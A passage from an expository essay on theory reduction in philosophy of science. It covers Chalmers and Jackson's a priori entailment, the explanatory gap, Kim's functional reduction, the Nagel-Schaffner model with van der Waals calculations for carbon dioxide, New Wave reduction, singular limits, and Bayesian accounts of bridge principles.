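Beth's theorem turns the links in a theory into definitions, so it doesn't help someone who has no links to start with. Some philosophers think such a person could still deduce higher-level truths from lower-level ones. On one proposal, anyone who knew all the lower-level facts and understood a higher-level concept could work out where the concept applies. On another, scientists define a higher-level property by what it does, then look for the lower-level property that does it.

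### Judging cases without a definition

An a priori truth is one we can know without evidence from experience, such as 7 + 5 = 12. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), Chalmers and Jackson argue that a complete lower-level description of the world implies ordinary truths about water and life, and that this implication is a priori. The paper develops a view that Chalmers defended in *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

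Chalmers and Jackson argue that the inference doesn't require a definition of "water" in the language of physics. They support this with a kind of story that Edmund Gettier made famous. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge. Readers can see this even though philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of knowledge after decades of trying.

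Readers may be applying an unstated rule, such as "a belief inferred only from a false belief is not knowledge." Chalmers and Jackson answer that philosophers test such rules against cases and drop the ones that conflict with their judgments about the cases, so those judgments don't depend on the rules.

The Gettier story already contains words like "believes" and "justification", which are much closer to "knows" than "electron" is to "water". Ned Block suggested to Chalmers and Jackson that a priori implications hold only within such families of terms. They reply that an implication from physics to water would have an enormously long if-part, so it is unsurprising that the familiar examples are all short and stay within a family. Their reply explains why we have no examples of the longer kind but does not provide one.

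### From particles to water

Chalmers and Jackson's complete description has four parts. P contains all the truths of microphysics, including its laws. Q says what every conscious being experiences. I is a marker that says "you are here, now". T says "that's all", meaning that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require. The argument about water then goes roughly as follows:

1. Very large numbers of H₂O molecules form a liquid that flows, freezes and fills lakes and seas (from P).
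2. This liquid looks clear to people and has little taste (from P and Q).
3. It is the liquid in our own lakes and seas (from I).
4. No further, nonphysical stuff shares those lakes and seas with it (from T).
5. If all of this is true, the liquid is water (from the concept of water).
6. So water is H₂O.

The first premise changes only the scale of the description, since both the particles and the liquid have positions, speeds and masses. If anyone doubts that the mass of a lake is the sum of the masses of its molecules, Chalmers and Jackson add that principle to P. The second premise needs Q because we recognize water partly by how it looks and tastes, and Chalmers and Jackson don't want to assume that physics alone determines what people experience.

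The third premise deals with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose lakes contain a liquid that behaves just like water but is a different compound, XYZ. If the universe contained both planets, we could not tell from a complete map of it which one was ours. The fourth premise is needed because P describes what exists physically but does not imply that nothing else exists.

The fifth premise contains the word "water", which the first four do not. By the rule of logic behind Nagel's connectability condition, the conclusion could not follow without a premise of this sort. Chalmers and Jackson say that the inference relies on no explicit bridging principle. Nagel could reply that the principle is merely unstated, like "whatever is red is coloured". So the programme keeps the link but makes it a matter of understanding the concept, so that the link needs no evidence of its own. Nagel had doubted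 that anyone could derive the temperature postulate from the meanings of its terms, but he was looking for an analysis that someone could write down.

Nobody could carry out the full deduction in practice. Chalmers and Jackson imagine a person with a supercomputer that stores P and a virtual-reality device that reproduces the experiences in Q. This person could inspect any region of the world and see whether it contained water. The thesis is about what someone could know in principle, so our limited memories don't refute it. They do prevent scientists from using the deduction as a method.

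### Block and Stalnaker's objections

Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny that truths about water follow a priori from physics. Yet water is physical, and scientists have explained it. If Block and Stalnaker are right, a failure to deduce truths about consciousness would not show that consciousness is nonphysical or beyond explanation. Polger also uses water as a counterexample to the demand for a priori deduction.

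One of their arguments is about Twin Earth, where "boiling" refers to something that happens to XYZ. The inhabitants would say that if there were H₂O behaving in a similar way, it wouldn't be boiling, so they could hardly deduce from physics that H₂O boils. Chalmers and Jackson reply that this confuses two sorts of conditional. If chemists find that our lakes have always contained XYZ, then water is XYZ. But given that our lakes contain H₂O, if they had contained XYZ instead, they would not have contained water. Both statements can be true. The a priori thesis concerns conditionals of the first sort, which are about what to conclude from a discovery, while the Twin Earth remark is of the second sort.

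Block and Stalnaker also describe "ghost heat", a nonphysical substance that has all the effects of heat and exists alongside moving molecules. P could be true in such a world, yet heat would not simply be molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson answer that T, the claim that nothing else exists, rules this world out. Block and Stalnaker had anticipated this answer and objected that T is not a claim of microphysics. Chalmers and Jackson agree, but say they never claimed that P was enough without T. The reply works, but belief in T must still rest on evidence and a preference for simple theories.

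A more serious objection is that our judgments about imagined cases may not be a priori. When we decide what to call water in an imagined world, we may be relying on theories and habits of reasoning absorbed from science. For example, we may have learned that the world is fairly simple, and may therefore prefer to count a single substance as water. Chalmers and Jackson ask us to imagine a less simple world, where two different liquids fill the lakes in equal amounts. We would say that there were two sorts of water. The belief that the world is simple can't justify that verdict, because it is false in the imagined world. Chalmers and Jackson extend the argument to any other empirical belief.

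This is a good reply for beliefs. But Block and Stalnaker also mention general principles of method, and a habit of preferring simple classifications isn't a claim, so no imagined world could make it false. Chalmers and Jackson would presumably treat such a habit as part of our concept of water. The two sides may then differ mainly over what to include in a concept.

Some concepts are also too vague to settle every case. Block and Stalnaker point out that doctors once found several diseases behind the symptoms called "rheumatism", and that the word then came to stand for the syndrome instead of any one disease. Chalmers and Jackson accept that the old concept may not have determined this new use, and that doctors could just as reasonably have kept the word for the most common disease. In such cases, someone who knew all the facts and fully grasped the concept would still have to decide how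 to apply it, and that decision is close to what Nagel called a convention.

### Do identities need explaining?

Block and Stalnaker hold that identities have no explanations. We can ask how scholars know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but it would be odd to ask why he was. If pain is a certain brain state, it would also be odd to ask why pain and that state occur together, since they are the same thing.

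Chalmers and Jackson think this confuses what exists with what we can know. Suppose someone accepts that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, published it as "Mark Twain", and is the person to whom our use of that name traces back, but denies that Twain existed. This person has no remaining fact to dispute. Anyone who understands both names can therefore deduce from other truths that Twain was Clemens. Similarly, someone who knew everything DNA does in reproduction and development could deduce that genes are DNA.

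Both sides are partly right. Nothing explains why a thing is itself, but we can often explain why the thing that fits one description also fits another. It remains an open question whether every identity in science allows an explanation of this kind.

### The explanatory gap

Consciousness is the disputed case. Saul Kripke argued that if pain is identical to the firing of C-fibres (nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever brain state is relevant), then neither could exist without the other. It seems that they could, so Kripke concluded that they are not identical. Heat also seems able to exist without molecular motion, but only because we are imagining something else that causes the sensation of heat. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

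In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), Levine draws a weaker conclusion from the same intuition. The identity may be true, but it leaves an "explanatory gap" because it doesn't explain why the firing of C-fibres should feel like pain. He adds that we therefore cannot determine exactly which identities between mind and brain are true. In a later paper, *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, he distinguishes two ways a physical theory might "leave out" experience. It might omit something that exists in addition to the physical world, or it might include everything that exists and still fail to explain what experience is like. Levine thinks the arguments establish only the failure to explain.

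*I am Joe's explanatory gap* illustrates the contrast with the example of Joe, who is looking at a mug of hot water. We can fully explain why the water is H₂O and why its heat is the motion of its molecules. We can't explain in the same way why the processes in Joe's brain make the mug look green to him rather than red.

*Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* lists Jackson (in his early work) and Chalmers among those who take the explanatory gap to support dualism, and Levine among those who don't. In their joint paper, Chalmers and Jackson leave open whether truths about experience follow a priori from physical ones. They argue that if they don't follow, an identity between pain and a brain state would play the same role in explanations as a basic law of nature. Neuroscientists would infer the identity from correlations and use it to derive other truths, but nothing would explain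 it.

Papineau offers materialists a way to accept the gap. Our everyday concept of water involves what water does, so we can learn from physics that H₂O does it. Our concepts of experiences may not involve any causal role. If so, no physical description could imply a priori that something is in pain, even if pain is entirely physical. This would explain why the deduction fails without positing anything nonphysical. Chalmers and Jackson would reply that Papineau's view makes identities between mind and brain unlike all other identities in science. They are right, but the objection is weaker if we have an independent reason to think concepts of experience are unusual.

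On internet forums about rationality, some people reject the idea of a "bridging law" between brain and mind. They argue that it comes from mistaking our ignorance for a fact about the world. Someone who hasn't done the arithmetic can imagine that 221 is a prime number, but it is 13 × 17, so it could not have been prime. Likewise, perhaps we can imagine a physical duplicate of a person that lacks consciousness only because we don't yet understand what "consciousness" refers to. The argument shows that being able to imagine something doesn't make it possible. But it doesn't show that the idea of such a duplicate contains a hidden contradiction, and anyone who hasn't found one must still add the link between brain and mind as a premise.

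### Kim's functional reduction

Kim wanted reductions without unexplained links. If we add to neuroscience a bridge law that pain occurs whenever a certain brain state does, we can derive that someone is in pain. But Kim complained that such a law doesn't explain why pain occurs with that state rather than another, which is what we most want to know. The law is itself the sort of correlation that a reduction should explain.

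His alternative, functional reduction, has three steps, which *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* illustrates with genes. For a gene that controls flower colour in peas, the steps are:

1. Define the gene by its causal role. It is whatever passes from parent to offspring and makes the difference between purple flowers and white ones.
2. Find what fills the role. Biologists discovered that it is a stretch of DNA.
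3. Explain how the DNA does this. DNA has two strands, and each unit on one strand pairs with only one type of unit on the other. When the strands separate, each one therefore guides the assembly of a new partner, and the cell ends up with two copies to pass on. Cells also use the sequence of units to build a protein. In peas, one such protein is needed to switch on the production of purple pigment, and white-flowered plants have altered sequences that don't yield a working version.

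After the third step, it would be strange to ask why this gene always accompanies this stretch of DNA, because being the gene just is doing this job, and we know how the DNA does it. The explanation also covers facts that classical geneticists discovered without molecular biology. For example, a plant with one working sequence and one altered sequence still makes the protein, so its flowers are purple.

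The method resembles an argument that Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, takes from Jackson. Temperature in gases is whatever plays the temperature role in gases, and mean molecular kinetic energy plays that role, so temperature in gases is mean molecular kinetic energy. The first premise comes from analysing the concept, and the second is an empirical discovery.

Block warns against identifying a functional property with whatever fills its role. Being a sleeping pill, for example, is multiply realized. Phenobarbital and diazepam have different chemical structures that both cause sleep, so being a sleeping pill can't be the same property as having either structure.

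Block earlier objected that local reductions leave out what all pains have in common, and he also applies this objection to Chalmers's method of deduction. With that method, one can deduce separately that a person and an octopus are in pain without identifying any physical similarity that explains why their pains feel similar.

### Do the links come back?

Ausonio Marras argued that functional reduction needs bridge laws, and so is not a real alternative to Nagel's model. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* agrees that it needs bridge principles of some sort and cites Fazekas (2009) among others who say so. The need arises at the second step. Classical geneticists define the gene in their own terms, such as "purple flowers", while molecular biologists describe DNA, proteins and pigment molecules. To recognize that the DNA fills the role, someone has to know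 that petals containing enough of this pigment are purple, which is a link from the lower level to the higher one.

Definitions of mental states raise the same issue. Block gives a deliberately silly theory on which sitting on a tack causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and the two together make a person say "ouch". To define pain without using any mental terms, we replace "pain" and "anxiety" with variables:

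x is in pain if and only if there are states P and Q such that sitting on a tack causes P, P causes Q, P and Q together cause saying "ouch", and x is in P.

A neuroscientist can now look for brain states that fill the roles of P and Q, without a separate bridge principle for pain or anxiety. But the definition still mentions tacks and saying "ouch", so to apply it the neuroscientist must be able to tell which nerve signals come from sitting on a tack and which muscle movements count as saying "ouch".

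Whether this matters depends on the words that remain. "The door stays shut when someone pushes it" describes motion and force, which mechanics also describes, so finding that a bolt keeps it shut requires no special link. "Purple" needs a link to pigments and light, but scientists can establish that link without knowing anything about genes. If a role involves other higher-level terms that also need definitions, the same difficulty arises for those terms.

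Morris (2009), in *Does functional reduction need bridge laws?*, replies that Marras has not shown that functional reduction must use bridge laws, and that even if it must, it would still differ from Nagel's model. The second claim seems right for the gene. "This gene is a stretch of DNA" would be a premise in a reduction on Nagel's model, but in a functional reduction biologists conclude it from the role, the molecular facts and some less controversial links about colour, so the method explains one link by using others. Some recent supporters don't present functional reduction as a way to avoid links. *Functional Reductionism in Physics*, for example, describes finding what fills a role as a way to connect the two levels.

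### Particular truths and laws

If Chalmers and Jackson are right, someone with the complete description could recognize that an islander who handed over a painted stone was paying a debt, provided the description also settles what the islanders believe and intend. Chalmers and Jackson think it does, but they don't rely on this claim. Someone with the description would not need a list of everything that can serve as money, so multiple realization wouldn't stop them from deducing particular truths. With T, they could also deduce general truths, such as that every coin ever made weighed less than a certain amount.

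But a true generalization may not be a law, as with the econophysicist's list. P includes the laws of physics, so the person could also work out what would happen in many economies that never existed. They might still find no regularity, just as there was no regularity about majorities when every switch copied the first. Chalmers and Jackson accept that an a priori implication may not reduce a higher-level property to any one lower-level property, because many different arrangements may be sufficient for the higher-level property.

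Functional reduction has a similar limit, because it supplies only one-way links if several structures fill a role. Kim, who had already denied that pain in general is a kind, concluded that all functional properties with causally different realizers have been "reduced – eliminatively" as useful scientific properties.

Scientists also never have the complete description. Chalmers and Jackson note that even "if a glass contains H₂O, it contains water" is not a priori, because someone who knew only what was in the glass would not know what fills the lakes and seas. The conditional becomes a priori only when we add much more information to its if-clause. A chemist with one sample and a few measurements has to rely on the shorter conditional, and needs evidence that it is true.

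## What if the higher-level theory is only approximately true?

In Nagel's model, a reduction derives the higher-level laws themselves. But many laws that scientists want to explain are slightly false. The Boyle-Charles law, for example, gives the wrong pressure for a highly compressed gas. If the lower-level theory, the bridge principles and the description of the conditions are all true, they cannot entail a false law.

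### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), used this point against Nagel's own example of an easy reduction, that of Galileo's science of falling bodies to Newton's physics. Galileo held that a body near the ground falls with constant acceleration. In Newton's physics the acceleration depends on the distance to the earth's centre, so it is about 0.003 per cent greater at the ground than 100 metres up. Galileo could not have measured such a small difference. Still, Newton's theory and a true description of the earth entail a law that is very close to Galileo's but inconsistent with it. To derive Galileo's law exactly, we would have to add the false premise that gravity is equally strong at every height.

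Feyerabend expects such conflicts because every measurement has a margin of error, and two inconsistent theories can both fit the measurements within that margin. He therefore rejects deducibility both as a description of what scientists do and as a rule they should follow. If a new theory had to entail the accepted laws, or at least be consistent with them, Galileo's law would have been a reason to reject Newton's theory.

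His other objection is that the old terms may have no counterpart in the new theory. Some medieval scholars held that a thrown stone keeps moving because the hand has given it an inner force, called impetus. They could say that the impetus of a body in empty space stays constant if no outside force acts on it. This resembles Newton's first law, and impetus, like Newton's momentum, is measured by mass times velocity. But impetus is supposed to cause the stone's motion, while momentum is a result of it. In Newton's physics, a body moving steadily through empty space needs no force to keep it going. The bridge principle "impetus = momentum" implies that such a force is present whenever something moves, so the principle is false according to Newton's theory.

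The two objections are hard to combine. If "acceleration" meant something different to Newton than to Galileo, Newton's law would not contradict Galileo's, so the first objection works only if at least some terms keep their meanings. The impetus case shows that a bridge principle can fail because the higher-level term refers to nothing, but not that this happens whenever one theory corrects another.

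Nagel replied in 1970 that the auxiliary assumptions of a derivation can include approximations. The false premise about gravity then stays in the derivation, and Galileo's law follows validly from it. But the derivation doesn't explain why the law works unless someone also shows that the falsehood makes little difference, as the figure of 0.003 per cent does.

### Correcting the theory before deriving it

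Kenneth Schaffner had proposed a different answer in 1967, which keeps the deduction but changes its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his conditions, which amount to four steps:

1. Correct the higher-level theory, so that it predicts more accurately in almost all cases.
2. Link any terms of the corrected theory that the lower-level theory lacks to lower-level terms.
3. Derive the corrected theory from the lower-level theory and these links.
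4. Show that the corrected theory is close to the original, and explain both why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did.

Newton's theory entails a corrected law for falling bodies, in which acceleration decreases slightly with height. Galileo's law was wrong because it ignored the distance to the earth's centre, but it worked because the heights he studied were tiny compared with that distance. Schaffner's own main example is the theory of light. Augustin Fresnel had found laws for how much polarized light a surface reflects and how much it lets through. Arnold Sommerfeld derived modified versions of these laws from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and their predictions are very close to those of the originals.

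According to Winther's *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction* (2009), Schaffner requires each term of the corrected theory to correspond to exactly one lower-level term that applies to the same things. The corrected theory must also stay close to the original. Winther argues that these requirements conflict when the original and lower-level theories have very different concepts, because a corrected theory that stays close to the original will not match the lower-level terms neatly.

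The history of the gene illustrates the problem. Endicott's *Reinforcing the Three 'R's* describes Schaffner's account, in which geneticists until the late 1950s defined a gene in three ways: as the smallest piece of a chromosome that could mutate, the smallest piece that could recombine with its partner chromosome, and the piece responsible for a single trait. These turned out to be different stretches of DNA, so geneticists introduced the words "muton", "recon" and "cistron". Each new word has a neater molecular counterpart than "gene" had, but the corrected theory replaces one concept with three, and only the cistron plays roughly the part of Mendel's gene.

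### The generalized model

Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann revised Schaffner's proposal in 2010 into the generalized Nagel-Schaffner model. They intend it for pairs of theories that describe much the same phenomena and that scientists still use, such as thermodynamics and statistical mechanics. Tešić's *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction* sets out the model's three steps. Scientists first add assumptions about a particular set-up to the lower-level theory and derive a special version of its laws, still in lower-level terms. They then use bridge principles to replace those terms with higher-level ones, which gives the corrected higher-level laws. Finally, they show that the corrected laws are "strongly analogous" to the original higher-level laws.

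Bridge principles therefore enter only at the second step, after most of the derivation has been carried out in the lower-level theory. In this model, they are factual claims that scientists in the field put forward. They may state identities, but a correlation that holds in fact is enough.

The model also requires that the added assumptions neither entail the higher-level theory by themselves nor use concepts foreign to the lower-level theory. The derivation of the gas law from the premise that Jupiter has moons breaks both rules, so the model excludes it.

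Reduction on this model is supposed to show that the two theories are consistent and to let evidence for one support the other. But the deduction shows only that the corrected theory is consistent with the lower-level one. Galileo's law still contradicts Newton's theory, however close the corrected law is to the original.

### Carbon dioxide in a small container

Van der Waals' equation corrects the Boyle-Charles law for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of gas, it is

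(p + a/V²)(V − b) = kT

The constant b allows for the space the molecules take up. They have less room to move than the whole volume V, so they hit the walls more often. The term a/V² allows for the attraction between molecules. Molecules near a wall hit it less hard because those behind them pull them back. The effect depends on the square of the density, because compressing the gas increases both the number of molecules near the wall and the number pulling on them.

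In the generalized model, the first step adds the assumptions about size and attraction to mechanics. This changes the earlier result pV = 2E/3 to

(p + a/V²)(V − b) = 2E/3

where E is still the energy of the molecules' movement from place to place. The second step uses the temperature postulate to replace 2E/3 with kT, which gives van der Waals' equation. The correction changes the mechanical assumptions but leaves the bridge principle as it was.

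For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K in a one-litre container, kT is again about 2,494 joules. Dividing by one litre (0.001 cubic metres) gives the ideal gas law's pressure, about 2.49 megapascals (MPa), or roughly 25 times normal atmospheric pressure. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 litres and a is about 0.364 Pa·m⁶. Dividing 2,494 joules by the 0.957 litres left after subtracting b gives 2.605 MPa. Subtracting 0.364 MPa for the attraction leaves about 2.24 MPa, so the ideal gas law's figure is about 11 per cent higher.

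The gap depends heavily on the volume:

| Volume of one mole at 300 K | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Ideal figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.0998 MPa | 0.0994 MPa | 0.4% |
| 1 litre | 2.49 MPa | 2.24 MPa | 11% |
| 0.2 litres | 12.5 MPa | 6.75 MPa | 85% |

Whether an 11 per cent error is acceptable depends on how the figure is used. An engineer checking that a tank is strong enough can accept it, because overestimating the pressure leaves a margin of safety. A chemist who measures 2.24 MPa and uses the ideal gas law to calculate the amount of gas will get 0.90 moles instead of 1, which could ruin an experiment.

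Under the generalized model, the corrected theory must share all the essential terms of the original and fit the evidence at least as well, but the model sets no numerical limit on the gap between the two. Van der Waals' equation meets both conditions, and it would still meet them if the gap were 50 per cent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sahotra Sarkar objects that "strong analogy" is too vague to define reduction precisely.

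Feyerabend similarly thought that approximation has a subjective element that no formal theory could capture. He is right that logic cannot determine the tolerance, but once someone has chosen one, whether a law meets it is a matter of fact. For example, the ideal gas law agrees with van der Waals' equation to within 1 per cent for a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K in any container larger than about 11 litres. Anyone who claims an approximate reduction should therefore state which quantity it concerns, how large an error it allows and under what conditions.

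In practice, the corrected law is rarely exactly true either. Van der Waals' equation, for example, is only approximately true of carbon dioxide, because real molecules are not hard spheres that attract one another in such a simple way. Feyerabend's objection therefore applies to the corrected law as well, although Schaffner's method makes the error smaller and helps to explain it.

### Building an image of the old theory

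Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and John Bickle developed a version of reduction, often called the New Wave, that does not use bridge principles as premises. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, scientists construct an image of the higher-level theory using only the lower-level theory's vocabulary. They deduce this image from the lower-level theory, usually with some limiting assumptions, and then compare it with the original theory. The deduction needs no bridge principles because it starts and ends in the same vocabulary.

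For a thin gas, the image of the Boyle-Charles law is pV = 2E/3, which has the same form as pV = kT if we pair 2E/3 with kT. This pairing is not a premise, and it doesn't by itself imply that temperature is molecular energy. If the match is good enough, physicists may conclude that it is. Churchland and Bickle think this is an advantage because we can find out whether the theories match without first knowing the bridge principles.

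The match can be better or worse. Churchland, quoted by Endicott, says that reduction "may be smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between". In a smooth reduction, scientists keep the old theory's entities and identify them with those of the new theory. In a very bumpy one, they conclude that the old entities never existed, as chemists did with phlogiston.

This approach deals well with impetus. The image of the old law is that a body's momentum stays constant if no force acts on it, which is true in Newton's physics. By comparing the two, we can explain why the old law gave the right speeds without falsely claiming that impetus is momentum.

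Ronald Endicott attacked the New Wave account in *Collapse of the New Wave* (1998). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he posed a dilemma. If the match is poor, the new theory has replaced the old one rather than reduced it. If the match is good, the New Wave account restates Nagel's model. The impetus case fits the first half of the dilemma, since we explain the old law's success but stop believing in impetus.

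The gas example fits the second half. The image relates pressure to energy, so we still need the temperature postulate to find that the two laws differ by 11 per cent at 300 K in a one-litre container. A defender of the New Wave account could reply that the pairing is only a guess, which the comparison then supports. But Nagel also arrived at the postulate by comparing two equations. The New Wave account may better describe how scientists come to accept a link, but a finished reduction of the gas law still needs that link.

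Endicott also thinks banning the old theory's vocabulary from the corrected version is too restrictive, because theories often develop together and borrow from each other. Supporters of the New Wave can fairly answer that Nagel's model, read strictly, does not allow for the bumpy cases. But Nagel did ask for reductions to correct the old laws, so the contrast is less sharp than they suggest.

The dispute matters most for theories of the mind. Bickle expects psychology to end up in the middle of the range, with neuroscience revising psychological concepts but not discarding them. Wright argues that this position is "eliminativist in disguise". In *Post-structuralist angst* (2001), Endicott makes a similar charge against "token reduction", Hooker's method of matching functions to structures case by case, which Bickle adopts. Endicott objects that it would eliminate functional concepts in successful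 sciences as well as doubtful ideas from everyday psychology.

### Limits that behave badly

Physicists often express closeness between theories as a limit. As the volume of a gas grows, the difference between van der Waals' equation and the ideal gas law shrinks toward zero. Thomas Nickles argued in 1973 that recovering an old theory in this way is a kind of reduction in its own right and justifies the old theory's continued use. He added that taking such a limit could sometimes provide the closeness that Schaffner's model requires.

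Einstein's special relativity gives another example. A body with mass m and speed v has momentum γmv, where

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. In Newton's physics the momentum is simply mv. At a tenth of the speed of light, γ is about 1.005, so Newton's figure is half a per cent too low. For an airliner, the error is less than one part in a trillion.

In these cases the lower-level result approaches the higher-level one smoothly. Robert Batterman argues that reduction fails when the limit is "singular", meaning that the behavior at the limit differs in kind from the behavior approaching it. His best-known example is a phase transition, such as water boiling. In thermodynamics, this is a discontinuity, or sudden jump, in a quantity calculated from the system's energy. In statistical mechanics, that quantity changes smoothly for any finite number of molecules, such as the number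 in a real kettle, and jumps only in the "thermodynamic limit", where the number of molecules and the volume both become infinite while the density stays the same.

Jeremy Butterfield and many others reply that a large finite system already behaves almost exactly as the infinite one does. For example, a curve might climb from 0 to 1 over an interval of 1/N degrees, where N is the number of molecules. With 100 molecules, the interval is a hundredth of a degree. The curve is continuous for every finite N, but with 10²³ molecules it is far too steep to be distinguished from a jump with any thermometer.

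Butterfield's side seems right about what we observe in a kettle. Batterman's argument is stronger if a phase transition is defined as a true discontinuity, because then no kettle has one. We can avoid this problem with Schaffner's method, by correcting the higher-level theory so that "phase transition" applies to extremely steep changes and linking the corrected term to the behaviour of finitely many molecules. Patricia Palacios similarly argues that Nagel's model and reduction by limits work together in phase transitions.

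A harder version of the dispute concerns universality. Near certain phase transitions, fluids and magnets obey the same quantitative laws even though they are made of very different things. Batterman and Margaret Morrison argue that the standard explanation relies on mathematical objects that are well defined only in the infinite limit. Alexander Franklin, Palacios and others argue that finite systems are enough to explain universality. Even if they are right, showing that one fluid behaves almost as thermodynamics predicts does not explain why magnets behave the same way.

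Not every limit is physically meaningful. Letting a container's volume grow makes physical sense because containers come in different sizes, but Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, has a single fixed value. Klaas Landsman nevertheless studies how classical physics emerges from quantum theory as this constant goes to zero. One way to interpret this limit is as a description of systems so large that the constant is negligible in comparison.

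Samuel Fletcher and others use topology, the mathematics of nearness, to say more exactly what it means for one theory to approximate another. Whether two things count as close can depend on which of their features we compare. The curve y = sin(1000x)/1000 never gets further than 0.001 from the line y = 0, so the two are close if we compare their heights. But the curve's slope swings between 1 and −1, while the line's slope is always 0, so the line is a poor approximation for predicting the curve's rate of change.

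Joshua Rosaler argues that most reductions in physics are local, relating two models of one system rather than two whole theories. On this view, the ideal gas model may reduce to a molecular model for the carbon dioxide in a 25-litre tank but not for the same gas squeezed into 0.2 litres. Rosaler also holds that reduction depends on where each theory succeeds in describing real systems, so mathematics alone cannot establish it.

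## What evidence can support a bridge principle?

A derivation gives us new reason to believe a higher-level law only if we have evidence for the bridge principle it uses. To test the temperature postulate, 2E/3 = kT, we could measure a gas's temperature and the energy of its molecules, and compare the two. But if we could find the energy only by reading a thermometer and applying the postulate, the two figures would agree even if the postulate were false.

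Measuring a gas's pressure doesn't independently test the postulate that its temperature is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Suppose a mole of gas fills 0.025 cubic metres at 99.8 kilopascals. By the mechanical result pV = 2E/3, its molecules have a total kinetic energy E of about 3,740 joules. The postulate then predicts a temperature of 300 K, which matches the thermometer reading. But every gas that obeys the Boyle-Charles law would pass this test, because we calculated the energy from pV, so the result only repeats the evidence for that law.

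Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann argued in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* that physicists find bridge principles the way Nagel found this one, by looking for a link that lets them derive one theory from another. A link found this way still needs its own evidence.

### Measuring molecular energy without a thermometer

Nagel avoided the circle by calculating molecular energy from viscosity and heat flow. He didn't work through an example, but viscosity shows how such a test could work. When one layer of gas slides past another, molecules move between the layers and carry momentum, which slows the faster layer and speeds up the slower one. If the molecules are hard spheres, doubling their average speed doubles the viscosity. Density makes no difference, because a denser gas has more molecules but each travels a shorter distance between collisions.

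According to the postulate, quadrupling the absolute temperature quadruples the molecules' energy and so doubles their average speed. The viscosity should therefore double. In air, it rises by a factor of about 2.6 between 300 K and 1,200 K. Physicists attribute the difference to the fact that real molecules are not hard spheres. Fast molecules deflect one another less than slow ones do, so they carry their momentum further. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment then tests the postulate together with a model of molecules, and a wrong prediction could come from an error in either.

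Otto Stern had made a more direct measurement in 1920. He heated a silver-coated wire in a vacuum and let silver atoms fly through a slit onto a plate. When he spun the apparatus, the plate moved slightly while the atoms were in flight, so they landed in a different place. From the size of the shift he calculated speeds of around 600 metres per second, close to what the postulate implies for silver near its melting point.

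Lorenzetti (2024), in *The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction*, claims that nobody can test bridge laws independently, and cites Nagel as granting this. But the cited passage gives only Nagel's case for treating the postulate as a convention, and Nagel goes on to give the opposing case.

Tešić mentions other experiments that support bridge principles, including James Joule's work on heat, which supports the link between temperature and molecular energy. Joule used falling weights to turn paddles in water and found that a given amount of mechanical energy always produced the same amount of warming. This suggests that the energy goes into the water, but it doesn't show how much of it becomes molecular motion.

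Another of Tešić's examples is the link between the "light vector", which is the vibrating quantity in the older wave theory of light, and the electric force in Maxwell's theory. Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves with electrical equipment and showed that they reflect and bend as light does. But these waves have an electric and a magnetic part, and either might have been the light vector. Otto Wiener tested this by shining light onto a mirror so that the incoming and reflected waves combined. At the mirror's surface, the electric part of the combined wave is close to zero and the magnetic part is strongest. A photographic film stayed clear there and darkened where the electric part was strong. Wiener's experiment is especially good evidence for a bridge principle because it favours one possible link over another.

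### How support passes between theories

Nagel also observed that a reduction lets evidence for one law serve as indirect evidence for others. *Confirmation and Reduction* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann 2010) makes this idea precise using Bayesian probability. On a Bayesian account, evidence supports a claim if learning it makes the claim more probable.

A network can represent the lower-level theory L, the higher-level theory H and the evidence for them. An arrow from one claim to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Before the reduction, each theory has an arrow to its own evidence, and both have arrows to some shared evidence. Nothing else connects the theories, so evidence that bears only on L does not change the probability of H.

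The reduction adds a chain of arrows:

L → L* → H* → H

L* is the special version of the lower-level law, such as pV = 2E/3. H* is the corrected higher-level law of the generalized Nagel-Schaffner model. For an ideal gas it needs no correction, so H* and H are both pV = kT. Two conditional probabilities stand for the bridge principle:

P(H* | L*) = 1

P(H* | not L*) = 0

So H* is certain if L* is true and has no chance of being true if L* is false.

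After the reduction, evidence for L also supports H, and evidence for H supports L, as long as L makes L* more probable and H* makes H more probable. The reduction also makes it more probable that both theories are true. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues use this joint probability to ask when scientists should accept a proposed reduction.

Tešić raises several objections to the way this network represents the bridge principle. pV = 2E/3 does not by itself make pV = kT certain, because that step needs the temperature postulate, which the network omits. The zero also makes L* and H* equivalent, so they must always be equally probable and either can be derived from the other, whereas Tešić thinks a reduction should run in only one direction. The equivalence also excludes partial reductions, in which only some of the higher-level laws follow from the lower-level theory.

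An obvious remedy is to replace the zero with some probability a between 0 and 1.

### A worked example

Suppose we are certain that any door with its bolt in the frame is locked. This is an upward link, from a lower-level property to a higher-level one. Let a be the probability that a particular door is locked if its bolt is not in the frame. If a is 0, the door is locked only if its bolt is in the frame, so the link is a biconditional. If a is more than 0, something else, such as an electromagnet, may be locking the door, and the link holds only in the upward direction.

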